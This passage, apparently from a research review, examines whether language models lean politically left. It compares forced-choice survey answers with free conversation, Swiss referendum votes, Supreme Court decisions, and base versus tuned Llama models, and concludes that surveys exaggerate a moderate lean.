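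Aldahoul and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes with a model for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers picked models that had given the most liberal or most conservative survey answers. They told some models to argue for that side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

Conversations with instructed models ended on the model's assigned side 60% of the time, compared with 50% for uninstructed models. If every conversation ended on one side or the other, chance would produce 50%, so a model's survey position on a topic may have had little effect on where a natural conversation ended. Natural conversations also had no detectable effect on people's opinions (−0.2 percentage points), while instructing a model to argue raised its persuasive effect by 10.6 points. A model can thus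 take a position in a survey that it barely expresses when people talk to it about the same topic.

### Principles and concrete decisions

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the Swiss study described earlier, shows that a model's lean can change even when both tests force a choice. All 66 models that answered the Smartvote questionnaire, which used a four-point scale, were left of the Swiss parliament's average position. Eight models gave usable votes on the real yes-or-no referendums.

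The study measured each model's lean by the rank correlation between parties' left-right positions and the model's agreement with them. A score of −1 means that agreement falls steadily from left to right. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. Average agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower on the referendums than on the questionnaire, but agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. Part of the drop comes from moving to a yes-or-no scale, but that wouldn't explain why agreement with the left-wing parties fell so much more.

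One likely reason is that left-wing parties more often support change. A model that is less likely to support proposals once they are specific will agree less with those parties, even if it doesn't favor conservative policies. Grok and Mistral fit this explanation well, since both rejected most progressive and most conservative proposals.

The models could also have learned the results from news coverage. They weren't significantly worse at matching the outcomes of votes held after their release, but there were few such votes. Learning who won also wouldn't by itself explain which party a model agreed with.

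That result covers only eight models and one country, so it may not generalize. However, Aldahoul and colleagues found something similar in the United States when they asked models to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents, partly because so many of the Court's decisions are nearly unanimous. Models seem to show less of a left lean when making concrete decisions than when answering survey questions.

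### Does forced choice reveal a lean or create one?

Tam argues in *The Neutral Mask* that forced-choice questions may create the left lean. A model that must agree or disagree with more regulation of corporations can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides, and the answer it gives instead may happen to count as progressive.

Tam gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 prompts, most of them the beginnings of sentences, and let them continue freely. The base model produced one-sided text, but it didn't always favor the same side. For example, it described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster. The tuned model produced balanced overviews of the political topics.

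Tam also scored the models' internal activity on a scale that separates Democrats' tweets from Republicans'. The range of scores shrank from 1.75 in the base model to 0.40 in the tuned one. The tuned model's text was neutral and almost all its scores were slightly on the Republican side, so this measure gives no evidence of a hidden liberal lean. But Tam didn't give either version a forced-choice test, so the results don't establish whether that format would have produced a lean. The model is also small and dates from 2024.

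Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B by forcing each to support or oppose the policies in the national election survey. On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the political centre, and base Llama was already somewhat liberal. The tuned versions scored about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06. Results were similar on the 2024 questions.

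If the format alone created the lean, the base models should have shown it just as strongly, because they faced the same two options. Their answers also stayed mostly the same when the researchers reversed the options, so random answering probably doesn't explain their position near the centre. Forced choice seems to bring out a lean that tuning added or strengthened.

The two Llama results are compatible, because tuning can make a model write more balanced text and also choose the liberal option more often when it has to choose. A weak preference would be enough to produce both results. Suppose a model favors the liberal side 55 to 45 on 80 of 100 questions, and the conservative side by the same margin on the other 20. If it always picks the side it favors, 80% of its answers are liberal, but if it writes freely and gives each side space in proportion, the liberal side gets only 53% of the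 text.

Forced-choice surveys probably exaggerate a real but moderate lean. Readers and AI judges still found most models somewhat liberal when the models could write freely, which would be hard to explain if the survey format were the only cause. But most political conversations with these models are less one-sided than their survey answers. Those answers better predict what happens when a user insists on a verdict or asks for a very short answer, because the model then has to leave out one side of the argument.
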